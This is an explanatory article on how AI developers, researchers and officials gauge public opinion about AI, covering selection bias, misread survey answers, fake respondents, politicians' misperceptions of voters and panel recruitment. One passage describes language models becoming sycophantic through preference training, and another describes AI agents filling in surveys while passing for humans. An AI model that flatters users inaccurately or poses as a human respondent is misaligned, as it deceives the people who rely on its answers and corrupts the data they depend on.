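# How AI developers, researchers and officials read public opinion about AI, and how the readings go wrong

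## Who reads public opinion about AI, and the three ways error gets in

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) is the range of views people hold on whether to welcome AI systems, what to fear from them, how they should behave and what governments should do about them. Nobody can observe it directly, so companies, researchers and officials infer it from surveys, social media posts, users' ratings of chatbots, letters to government and organised consultations, and then act on their conclusions.

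Checking whether a reading of public opinion is right requires a definition of public opinion. For measurement, it is the share of a stated population that would sincerely give a certain answer to a certain question at a certain time. That share depends on the population (adults, voters, the users of one chatbot) and on the question. People in politics often mean something looser. Herbst's *Reading Public Opinion* examined how legislative staff, activists and journalists judge what the public thinks, and concluded that many of them dismiss the mass public as uninformed and treat interest groups and the media as its representatives. A staff member who says "the public wants this" may be relying on a call from a trade association.

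### The readers and their sources

AI developers have the most direct use for opinion, because it can alter the product. Their main product is the language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes by doing this repeatedly. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on human judgements. Usually, people compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, then adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. The language model therefore picks up tastes that the raters share. If they like being told they are right, it can become sycophantic, which means it tends to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

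Public opinion also influences the written rules for AI models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a set of requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, and changed parts of the document where the two differed. OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a framework for training, according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, so rewording a rule can change how the models behave.

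Developers also read public opinion for policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a survey of 51,993 Americans from the polling firm YouGov's online panel alongside its own proposals for regulation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's earlier *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews that an AI interviewer held in December 2025 with Claude users in 159 countries, so it left out people who do not use Claude. Anthropic also uses the interview answers as product feedback to improve its models.

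Safety researchers and advocates want to know which risks worry people, and want evidence that will move a developer or a legislature. In June 2023 the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran an exercise in which 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked statements about what would make AI safe. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider and respond to the results, according to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*. More often the evidence is a poll about a particular measure, which supporters can use to argue for it. Common Dreams put the poll figure for one bill in its headline, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported poll support for a federal AI agency.

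Legislators and regulators read public opinion to decide what to propose and to judge what they can get passed. Some governments commission surveys. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), for example, included AI in a survey of 30,698 adults. Others invite anyone to write in. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, heard from over 11,300 participants in a 30-day consultation, which it summarised in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Legislative offices listen to the constituents who contact them, but on most issues hardly anyone does, and the offices then turn to organised groups with a stake in the issue.

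These readers draw on a handful of sources, which differ mainly in how a voice gets in:

- A probability sample is a survey sample drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, which nobody can join by volunteering.
- An opt-in sample consists of people who signed themselves up for surveys, usually online and for a reward.
- Social media posts come from whoever chooses to post, on whatever they choose to post about.
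- Feedback buttons, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, record the verdicts of the users who bother to click.
- Public comments and letters come from people and organisations who answer an official invitation or write to a representative.
- Commissioned consultations gather a group that a developer or government has recruited, and ask it to rank, discuss or propose.
- Simulated respondents are language models that a researcher openly uses to predict what people would answer; a set of them is a silicon sample.

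Developers, researchers and officials can all get public opinion wrong by listening to people who don't represent the public, by misinterpreting what people say, or by counting opinions that don't come from real people. Distinguishing these errors is useful because a fix for one often does nothing for another.

### Hearing the wrong people

Selection bias is the error that arises because those who are heard differ from those who are not. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how large it is. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a population in which each person either responds or does not, and gives this identity for the gap between the average among those who responded and the average in the population:

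**error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ**

Here f is the fraction of the population that responded. The standard deviation σ measures how much opinion varies, and is 0.5 when a yes/no question splits the population evenly. The correlation ρ, taken across the whole population, is between responding and holding the opinion. It is zero when people with the opinion are as likely to respond as people without it, and positive when they are more likely to.

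To derive this, we give each person a 1 for responding and a 0 for staying silent. The average opinion among respondents minus the average in the population equals the covariance between this indicator and the opinion, divided by f. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the indicator's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the expression above. The result is exact for a random sample, a website poll or a pile of letters.

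Suppose 1% of a population responds to a yes/no question on which the population is evenly divided, and the correlation is 0.02. The middle term is √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.95, so the error is 0.02 × 9.95 × 0.5, which is just under 0.10. About 60% of the responses are therefore "yes", compared with 50% in the population.

A correlation as small as 0.02 means that about 1.2% of the "yes" side responded and about 0.8% of the "no" side. In a country of 200 million adults, evenly split, that makes 1.2 million responses against 0.8 million. The usual formula for a random sample would give these two million responses a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the result would be ten points out.

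Meng also converts such data into an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. It is roughly f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ², which here comes to 25. Both a random sample of 25 people and these two million responses have a typical error of ten points. If the population doubles while the fraction f and the correlation ρ stay the same, four million responses still have an effective sample size of 25. The estimate looks more precise but is no more accurate, which Meng calls the "Big Data Paradox."

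The example's correlation of 0.02 is a fifth of the maximum possible, about 0.1, when 1% of people respond and opinion is evenly split. Meng's estimate from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election was smaller in magnitude, about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. Even that correlation would make 2.3 million responses only as informative as a random sample of about 400 people.

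The best-known demonstration comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when survey estimates of vaccination could be checked against official records. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a survey run through Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week. Harvard (2021) reported that by the end of May 2021 this survey put uptake among adults at 70%, while the official count was 53%. A large Census Bureau survey was 14 points too high. A much smaller survey by the polling firm Ipsos was very accurate, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA*. With some 255 million adults in the country, a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and responding is enough to produce the Facebook survey's 17-point error.

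A large sample does help once it covers most of the population. At f = 80%, the same correlation of 0.02 gives an error of half a point, which is why a tax register can be more accurate than a survey. Opinion data about AI almost never come near that coverage.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the responses alone, because those leave out the people who didn't answer. Meng could estimate it for 2016 from the election result, and the vaccine researchers had the official count. No official record exists of what people think about AI, so a reader of AI surveys usually has to guess ρ from surveys on other subjects.

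Pollsters try to reduce the correlation by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. This often helps, but Meng shows that it rarely makes the error as small as that of a true random sample. Anthropic weighted its survey by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and stated a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points. That margin covers only the chance error from random sampling. If people who worry about AI were still 2.4% more likely than others to be in the sample after weighting, an even split would come out as 50.6% worried, an error from selection bias alone as large as the stated margin.

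Random sampling does not remove the problem either, because the people invited still choose whether to reply. DSIT drew its addresses at random from the Royal Mail's list, and an estimated 21% of the adults living at them responded. Random selection guards against people volunteering themselves or signing up in groups, but the adults who responded may still differ from those who didn't in how much they care about technology.

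*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, objects to using Meng's correlation as a general grade for surveys. It argues that the framework leaves out every source of survey error except sampling bias, and that it gives little help in judging whether a survey can track trends. Meng had already stated the first limit, that the identity applies statistically only where one can trust the recorded answers. The second objection is fair, because a survey that is ten points too high every month can still show correctly that opinion is rising.

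### Misreading what people said

A survey can mislead readers even when exactly the right people respond and all of them are sincere. The wording of a question can push people towards one answer. Some people show acquiescence, a tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" whatever the question, and others hide a view that they think is unpopular. The analyst's choices also affect the reported figure. When Anthropic reported that 64% of Americans worried about AI taking jobs, it counted the top four points of a five-point scale, from "somewhat worried" upwards. That choice was defensible, and the company disclosed it, but the figure does not mean that two-thirds of the country is seriously alarmed.

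The risk grows as the reader's conclusions go further beyond what people did. Participants in OpenAI's exercise mostly ranked answers and explained their rankings, and they did not review the Model Spec itself. Researchers, and a language model working in parallel, inferred from this which general rules the participants would want. A person who ranks an answer last may dislike its politics or only its tone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not taken the final proposals back to the participants and that its interpretation might not match what they meant.

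Canada's consultation shows the same gap at a larger scale. ISED used four language models to read about 64,600 written responses and identify common themes. The ministry said that people had checked the work at several stages and that at least 90% of responses were sorted successfully. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, pointed out that the ministry had not explained how it judged success. Even if the 90% figure is right, more than 6,000 responses could be under the wrong heading. BetaKit later ran its own keyword count to get a better sense of how common each theme was, and described it in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. But a keyword count only registers that someone mentioned a topic and can miss which side they took.

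No simple mathematical identity describes this kind of error. Meng calls it a much harder problem that requires knowledge of the subject and assumptions about how people answer. Collecting more responses does not help, because the same misunderstanding remains in a larger sample while the margin of error shrinks.

### Counting voices that are not real

Some responses do not come from sincere members of the public. A bogus respondent is a person who answers a survey without trying to be truthful, usually to collect the reward. A synthetic respondent is an AI agent that fills in a survey while passing for a human. Outside surveys, there is astroturfing, which is organised or paid activity made to look like spontaneous support or opposition from ordinary people. Influence operations are coordinated, usually covert campaigns to sway a public debate, often on behalf of a state.

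The fraction of responses, posts or votes that come from such sources is the contamination share, written ε. If p is the share of sincere responses that say "yes", and q is the share of false ones that do, then simple averaging gives:

**observed share = (1 − ε)p + εq**

If the public is evenly divided and 2% of responses are false, all of them "yes", the observed "yes" share is 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02, or 51%, so a tie looks like a narrow majority. If only 1% of people hold a view and 5% of responses are false, again all "yes", the observed share is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or just under 6%, so the view looks about six times as common as it is.

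Rearranging gives a distortion of ε(q − p), which can never exceed the contamination share. When one side leads by thirty points, a few per cent of false responses hardly matter. They matter a great deal in a close vote, and most of all for rare opinions and experiences, where false responses can outnumber true ones. False responses can distort a result even if they don't lean one way. People who click at random will say "yes" about half the time. If they make up 5% of the sample, they leave an even split unchanged but turn a true 1% into about 3.5%.

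Anyone who knew ε and q could solve the formula for p and correct the result, but both are hard to estimate in practice. DSIT removed 1,477 of its 32,175 completed questionnaires, or 4.6%, after quality checks. That share doesn't measure lying, because people can fail the checks for other reasons and a careful liar can pass them. Machine-written text makes detection harder. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) reports falsified responses in both of the surveys it covers. An automatic detector caught most of them but missed several that participants had lightly edited. Some of these participants seem to have been real people who had a language model write their answers, so checking that the respondent was human would not have caught them.

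*The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (de Souza Santos, Santos and Baldassarre, 2026) re-examined four survey datasets for suspicious answers and concluded that the effect of fraudulent AI-generated responses may differ with the type of analysis. It recommends combining several checks, especially when a study relies on open-ended answers. Its evidence comes from surveys about software work and does not show what share of responses to AI policy surveys is contaminated.

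Errors of different kinds can also offset one another. In the earlier example, 60% of two million responses said "yes" though the country was evenly divided. If opponents had added enough false "no" responses to make up 5% of the total, the observed "yes" share would have been 57%. An analyst who deleted every fake would move the figure back up to 60%, further from the true 50%.

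## How accurately insiders guess what the public thinks

Without a survey, developers and officials form their impression of public opinion from conversations, letters, news coverage and social media posts. To test that impression, a researcher has to ask insiders what share of the public holds a view and compare their guesses with what the public says. Many comparisons only ask insiders and the public for their own views, which doesn't test how well insiders know public opinion, since an AI researcher can disagree with most people and still know what they think.

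### AI experts and the public

The best-known comparison for AI is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by drawing home addresses at random, but refusals and dropouts leave a cumulative response rate of only 3%.

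The experts were harder to sample because nobody keeps a register of them. Pew Research Center listed authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, including large research meetings, trade shows and events on government policy. It found email addresses for 7,933 people who seemed to live in the United States, and about 13% of them completed the survey. Few people responded to the first invitations, so Pew paused until the autumn term, rewrote the invitations and added a $25 gift card. It had no reliable figures for weighting the experts' answers, so it left them unweighted and described them as representing only the experts who replied.

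Among those experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. Experts were also more likely to think AI would be good for the country over the next 20 years (56% against 17%). The experts' 56% depends on the mix of men and women who replied, because 63% of the men thought so but only 36% of the women. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 50%.

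The public was not gloomier than the experts on every question. Similar shares of both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives (57% of experts and 55% of adults), and majorities of both worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers' jobs, with 62% expecting losses compared with 33% of the public.

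All these figures compare people's own views, but Pew also asked the experts one question about the public, which was how often people in the United States interact with AI. McClain and colleagues reported the results in a chapter on AI in daily life. Of the experts, 79% answered "almost constantly" or "several times a day", but only 27% of adults described themselves that way. Another 30% of adults said about once a day or several times a week, and 43% said less often. The typical adult was therefore in the middle group, and most experts guessed too high.

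The experts' guess was too high, but it is hard to say by how much. They picked a frequency and did not estimate a percentage of people, so subtracting 27 from 79 does not measure their error. The adults may also have undercounted, since people often use AI without knowing it, for example when it chooses the posts they see on social media. By February 2026, the share of adults reporting contact several times a day or more had risen to 36%, according to Pew Research Center's *36% of Americans say they interact with AI at least several times* (2026), but the typical adult was still in the middle group. The experts were also guessing about behaviour, and an expert who gets that wrong might still judge opinion well.

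In a smaller comparison, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public in 2025 (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026). They found that 31% of practitioners favoured training AI models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. They also found that 83% of the public called AI's present effect on society negative, compared with 46% of practitioners.

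The sample is too unrepresentative for those percentages to describe either group at large. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people answer each other's surveys, and they asked participants to share the survey. Most respondents were European, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. The paper acknowledges most of these limits. The results also differ from Pew's. About half of these practitioners expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative, whereas most of Pew's experts expected it to be good for the country. Among the public, 77% expected a negative long-term effect, compared with 40% of US adults according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). Country and wording may explain part of these differences,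 but recruitment probably does too.

Neither survey asked experts to estimate what share of the public holds a given opinion, and neither reports separate results for safety researchers or for staff at the companies building the leading models. The evidence for that circle is closer to testimony. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that covers AI risk, told Pew's Eileen Yam that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI were "completely out of touch" with how the public feels. Insiders can know that the public is worried and still be wrong about why. Wiblin was most surprised by the reasons people gave for rating AI's risks as high. The largest group, 27%, mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, and only 9% mentioned job losses.

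### What politicians believe about voters

Political scientists have directly tested politicians' guesses about public opinion. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed American politicians in 2012 and 2014. About 1,800 candidates for state legislatures, a fifth of those invited, answered the main survey, and 685 of them already held office. Each candidate estimated what percentage of people in the district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." The researchers compared these estimates with a survey in which 56,200 people had responded to almost identical statements.

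| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always allowed | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for some undocumented workers | 46% | 37% |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% |

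The errors all ran in the same direction, with politicians overestimating how conservative their constituents were. Republicans were further off, but Democrats made the same mistake. Politicians knew something about their districts, since those in more liberal places gave more liberal estimates, but the estimates were too conservative almost everywhere.

Some of this error could come from uncertainty. People who have no idea tend to guess near 50%, so they underestimate support for popular policies and overestimate it for unpopular ones. That might explain much of the 36-point error on background checks, but it can't explain the errors on two other policies. A majority supported the assault rifle ban, yet the average estimate was clearly below 50%. On legal status for undocumented workers, the estimate was further from 50% than the true figure.

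*Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, compared how accurately politicians and ordinary citizens estimate public opinion. The study interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Outside Switzerland, 488 of them estimated national or regional support for eight policy proposals. They got the majority's position wrong 29% of the time, and 70% of those mistakes concerned proposals on which at least 60% of the public agreed. Their estimates were off by 17.6 percentage points on average, compared with 20.9 for citizens, so politicians' experience and incentives had made them about three points more accurate. They were no better at judging their own party's voters.

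Both groups beat random guessing, but that is a low bar. Suppose the true share is t and someone picks a number at random between 0 and 1. The guess falls below t with probability t and is then t/2 away on average. It falls above t with probability 1 − t and is then (1 − t)/2 away. The expected error is therefore:

**(t² + (1 − t)²)/2**

Someone who picked a number at random between 0% and 100% would be wrong by an average of 25 points when the public is evenly split and 41 points when 90% agree. Someone who answered "50%" every time would do better, because their error would just be the distance between the true share and 50%. If the majorities on a set of proposals averaged 65%, that person would be off by an average of 15 points, which is closer than the average politician in the study.

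*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2024) found the conservative lean in these countries as well, among a majority of the 866 representatives.

All these studies assume that a survey accurately measures public opinion. If a question's wording inflates support for a policy, a politician who correctly expects the policy to do worse in an actual vote will look mistaken. Wording might account for a few points of error on some items, but hardly for errors of 18 or 36 points.

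### Why the guesses go wrong

One proposed cause is projection, the tendency to assume that others share one's views. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, tested this with six surveys of Swedish members of parliament between 1985 and 2006, each answered by over 90% of members. Members said whether most of their own party's voters supported various policies, and Pereira compared their answers with surveys of those voters. Members were right 73% of the time. With other factors held at typical values, Pereira's model predicts that members identify the majority view among their party's voters 90% of the time when they share it but only 52% of the time, little better than chance, when they don't.

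The same link would also appear if politicians adopted positions they believe their voters hold. Pereira thinks this plays a small part and points to psychology experiments in which people who were randomly given an experience or opinion then overestimated how common it was. The experiments are good evidence that projection exists, but they don't show how much of the Swedish gap comes from it.

Projection also affects people who never face voters. In *The people think what I think*, Furnas and LaPira (2024) studied lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and other unelected participants in American politics. According to the summary in Baldwin, Becker and colleagues' *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, strong supporters of a policy overestimated public support for it by about ten points, and strong opponents underestimated it by about the same amount. In an interview for the Niskanen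 Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, Furnas said the effect persisted however the researchers divided the data, including by how much people trusted partisan news.

Projection cannot explain why Democrats overestimated conservatism, since a liberal who projects should make the opposite mistake. Broockman and Skovron suggest unequal contact as an explanation. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to report having contacted their representative in the US House, and they were especially likely to contact Republican politicians. Politicians can therefore mistake a vocal minority for a majority. The researchers found no such imbalance in earlier decades, when politicians did not show the same one-sided error. This timing fits their explanation, but the evidence is only correlational.

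In the Swedish data, members of parliament were 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority view among their party's supporters when white-collar voters disagreed with it. Disagreement among lower-status voters had no such effect. The white-collar effect was about 18 points for members who never met blue-collar unions and 12 points for those who met them once or twice a month. Unequal contact would produce this pattern, but the difference between these groups was only borderline statistically significant, and members chose whom to meet.

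People who see a group as very unlike themselves can also make the opposite mistake from projection, relying on a stereotype and exaggerating how much the group disagrees with them. AI experts could overestimate how much the public welcomes AI by projecting their own views, or overestimate how much the public fears it by relying on a stereotype. Finding out which mistake they make would require a survey that asks them to estimate what percentage of the public holds a given view, as Broockman and Skovron asked politicians to do.

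### Whether better information helps

Pereira also ran an experiment with 2,917 local elected officials in Switzerland. A few days before two national referendums, they predicted the vote in their own municipalities, so their guesses could be checked against actual results rather than a survey. Some officials, chosen at random, first read a prompt. Encouraging them to consider the whole electorate, and not just the people who came to mind most easily, raised their chance of naming the majority side by 4 to 9 percentage points. A prompt against projecting their own views onto voters made officials less likely to overestimate support for measures they favoured, but no better at naming the majority side. A simple reminder can therefore improve guesses, but this does not prove that unequal contact caused the original errors, because the prompts did not change whom officials had contact with.

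Poll results can change decisions as well as beliefs. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll of constituents changed how legislators voted. Walgrave and colleagues cite one such experiment, on state legislators in New Mexico, as evidence that perceptions of public opinion affect what politicians do. But in the field experiments, a few dozen calls from constituents could also change votes, so a legislator willing to follow an accurate poll may be just as willing to follow callers whose views aren't typical of the district.

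## Random samples and volunteer samples in surveys about AI

Polls about AI can differ by far more than their margins of error, and their results depend heavily on how the pollster found the respondents. Most online polls draw on a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires. Organisers of a probability panel invite people at random, whereas people sign themselves up for an opt-in panel.

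### How Pew recruits and weights its panel

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how it surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 through its American Trends Panel, one of the best-documented probability panels. About once a year, Pew uses the US Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, to draw a random sample of adults to recruit. It posts a letter and an advance payment to each selected household and asks for the adult with the next birthday, so that the person most eager to take surveys isn't always the one who answers. That adult completes a recruitment survey and may then be invited to join the panel. Members answer online or by telephone and receive between $5 and $20 for each survey.

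Pew then weights the answers. Each member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of recruitment, so someone with half the usual chance counts double. Pew adjusts these weights until the panel matches the population, then corrects for having invited some groups at higher rates. It adjusts the weights again so that the people who completed the survey also match the population, and trims the most extreme weights so that a few respondents can't dominate the result. The population figures cover age, gender, education, race and region, as well as volunteering, religion, party, how often people use the internet, and whether and how they voted in 2024.

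Unequal weights make a survey less precise. A simple random sample of 3,488 people would have a margin of error of about ±1.7 percentage points. Pew's is ±1.8, the same as for a simple random sample of roughly 3,000 people.

### Concern about AI since 2021

Pew has used this panel six times to ask Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center (2026) published the full series.

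| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The overall figure has barely changed since. If each survey has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, the difference between two surveys has a margin of about 2.5 points, so none of the changes since 2023 is statistically significant.

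That flat line combines opposite changes by age. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

Pew has changed the question's wording and how it interviews people. The 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, but the December 2022 survey used the newer wording and gave nearly the same result. Pew ran the panel entirely online until June 2024 and has since interviewed some members by telephone. Only 126 of the 3,488 people in the latest survey answered that way, too few to shift the total much.

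### Whether a 3% response rate ruins the series

The main objection to these figures is that they include very few of the people Pew approaches. Of the people Pew tried to recruit, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those invited to join, 74% agreed, 40% of those who agreed were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the members Pew then contacted completed the survey. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%, whereas counting only the last stage would give 86%. Some other panels report higher response rates only because they leave stages out, as NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* (2024) points out. NORC is a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs a competing panel.

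A low response rate distorts survey results only through selection bias. If only 45% of adults were really more concerned than excited, concerned adults would have to be about a third more likely than everyone else to take part for Pew to record 52%. That is possible. The 2023 jump is much harder to explain this way, because if true concern had stayed at 38%, concerned people would have had to become about 77% more likely than others to take part within eight months. The surveys are therefore better evidence that concern rose than of the exact share of adults who were concerned.

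Comparisons with official figures also support the panel. An older Pew study compared a telephone survey that had a 9% response rate with one that reached 22% through extra effort, and Research Live's *Telephone response rates fall to 9%, says Pew report* describes few differences between them. The clearest bias was that people who answered polls volunteered more and took part in more civic activities than people who didn't. A later Pew study in the series concluded that "response rate is an unreliable indicator of bias".

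Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three probability panels and three opt-in samples against government data on 28 subjects such as employment, health and benefits. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The probability panels had one consistently large error. They overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, which again suggests that they include too many civic-minded people. Pew now includes volunteering and turnout in its weighting.

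None of these benchmarks measures an attitude, and weighting can fail on questions that have no benchmark. Verasight, a survey company, notes that all 81 probability-based samples in one comparison overstated Joe Biden's vote share in 2020. If the errors were random, some samples would have understated it. Verasight has a commercial interest in the argument, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. The polling firm SSRS, which carries out Pew's surveys, says that records of who answers within a panel can't show whether people who join panels think differently from people who refuse to join.

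There is some reason to suspect that people who join survey panels view AI differently from those who don't. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a panel that combined humans and AI. Those who thought they would had clearly more positive attitudes to AI than those who didn't (3.63 against 3.13 on the study's scale), and more of them were men. The two groups did not differ in education, so weighting by education could not have removed the difference. The question was hypothetical and concerned an unusual panel whose invitation mentioned AI, whereas Pew recruits for surveys on every subject. But if people who view AI positively are even somewhat more likely to join Pew's panel, its figures understate concern about AI.

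### How companies fill an opt-in panel

Opt-in panel companies recruit people by advertising on social media and search engines, offering rewards through websites, or letting people enrol directly. Many polls combine respondents from several of these panels. The Harvard Harris Poll (2026), for instance, drew 1,776 registered voters from "a broad variety" of panels over two days in July.

The buyer of a poll often can't find out much about this stage. The pollster Gary Langer asked panel companies how they recruit and described their answers in a conference talk. One said it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to include a banner advertisement on a social media site (Langer 2026, *Opt-in Online Research*). Many companies also use routers, programs that screen people with a few questions and send each person to a survey that needs them. If a router sends beer drinkers to a survey about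 beer, they never reach the political survey further down the queue. A poll about AI could lose heavy software users to a product test in the same way, without the pollster knowing.

Nobody can calculate a volunteer's chance of selection, so analysts usually give everyone an initial weight of 1 and then adjust the sample to match the population on traits such as age and education. Some instead set quotas, which limit in advance how many people from each group may take part. The Harvard Harris Poll adds income, party and ideology to the weighting. It also uses propensity scores, which estimate from people's characteristics how likely they are to be in an online sample, and gives more weight to people who seem unlikely to be in one.

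The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, has called it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample. But its code of conduct allows pollsters to state a measure of precision if they describe the statistical model behind it and check the assumptions. The margin of error Anthropic states for its YouGov survey depends on such assumptions because the respondents were not chosen at random.

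### What happens on questions about AI

Opt-in samples can be very inaccurate on the question Pew asks in its series. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) wanted the public to set objectives for how a language model should respond to people asking about mental health. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the population on gender, age and party. In that sample, 29% were more excited than concerned about AI and 19% were more concerned than excited. Pew's 2023 figures were 10% and 52%.

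The skew probably did little harm to that project's main result. Konya and colleagues also calculated support within groups, including people with different levels of excitement about AI, and support for the final objectives was at least 92% even in the least supportive group. If they had used the same sample to estimate how many Americans worry about AI, their estimate would have been badly wrong.

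Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, a study for the Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and animals. In late 2024 they gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 Americans on Prolific, using its "Representative Sample" option, and to 1,099 Americans recruited to match the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. The differences between the two samples were statistically significant on 82% of the items. Prolific respondents saw less risk in AI, had less moral concern for AI systems, and were less likely to support banning the development of sentient AI (57%, compared with 66% in the other sample).

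Pauketat and colleagues call the census-matched sample nationally representative, but its members came from iSay/Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other online panels that people also volunteer to join. The study therefore shows how far two opt-in samples can disagree, but it can't show how far either is from the truth. Part of the gap may also come from the weighting, since the researchers weighted the Prolific answers by age, sex and race, and the census-matched answers by education, income and region as well.

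Still, the Prolific sample looks less plausible on experience with AI. In that sample, 64% had held a conversation with a robot or AI and only 16% reported none of the listed experiences, compared with 29% and 48% in the census-matched sample. Results from NORC's probability panel also suggest lower use, although the questions and dates differed. Yan (2025), in *What the Data Really Say About Americans' AI Use*, reports that 51% of Americans never used AI for personal activities, 14% used it daily, and 58% of employed people never used it at work.

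Reported use of AI also varies between volunteer panels. *Everyone's Using Generative AI…Right?*, by the sample supplier EMI, found that reported use of ChatGPT ranged from 26% in one panel to 55% in another. EMI sells blends of several panels, so the finding suits its business, but a gap this large could reverse a headline about whether most people use ChatGPT.

A German comparison suggests that attitudes suffer less than use. GESIS, a social science institute, built a panel in 2023 partly from 1,768 people who clicked on advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and partly from 800 members of a national random-sample survey. To compare them, GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) takes each possible answer, divides the gap between the two groups by the random sample's share, and averages the results:

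**average relative difference = mean of |advert share − random share| / random share**

The two samples differed by 37% on use of ChatGPT, and regular users were twice as common among the people recruited by advertisement. The samples differed by 15% on four statements about AI. These differences are relative, so if half of the random sample agreed with a statement, a 15% difference would be a gap of 7 or 8 percentage points, which is still considerable. People in the random sample had agreed to join a panel that tracks members' web use, so that sample may itself contain too many people who are comfortable with technology.

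Earlier research on online privacy found much the same division. In *Replication*, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022) asked 800 people recruited through Prolific's representative-sample option 30 questions from a Pew survey. The answers were generally close to Pew's on experiences, perceptions and beliefs, but far off on technical knowledge and social media use. Tang and colleagues attributed the differences to Prolific users being more technical than the public. The gap in Konya and colleagues' sample shows that the close match on beliefs about privacy doesn't extend to every belief about AI, perhaps because enthusiasm for AI is closely related to what draws people to sites like Prolific.

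### Why quotas for age and sex do not fix this

Quotas and weights rest on the assumption that, within each group, people who take part think like people who don't. An analyst who gives extra weight to the few young women in a sample is assuming that their views match those of young women who didn't take part. The assumption fails when people of the same age and sex differ in how much they like technology and the enthusiasts are more likely to sign up.

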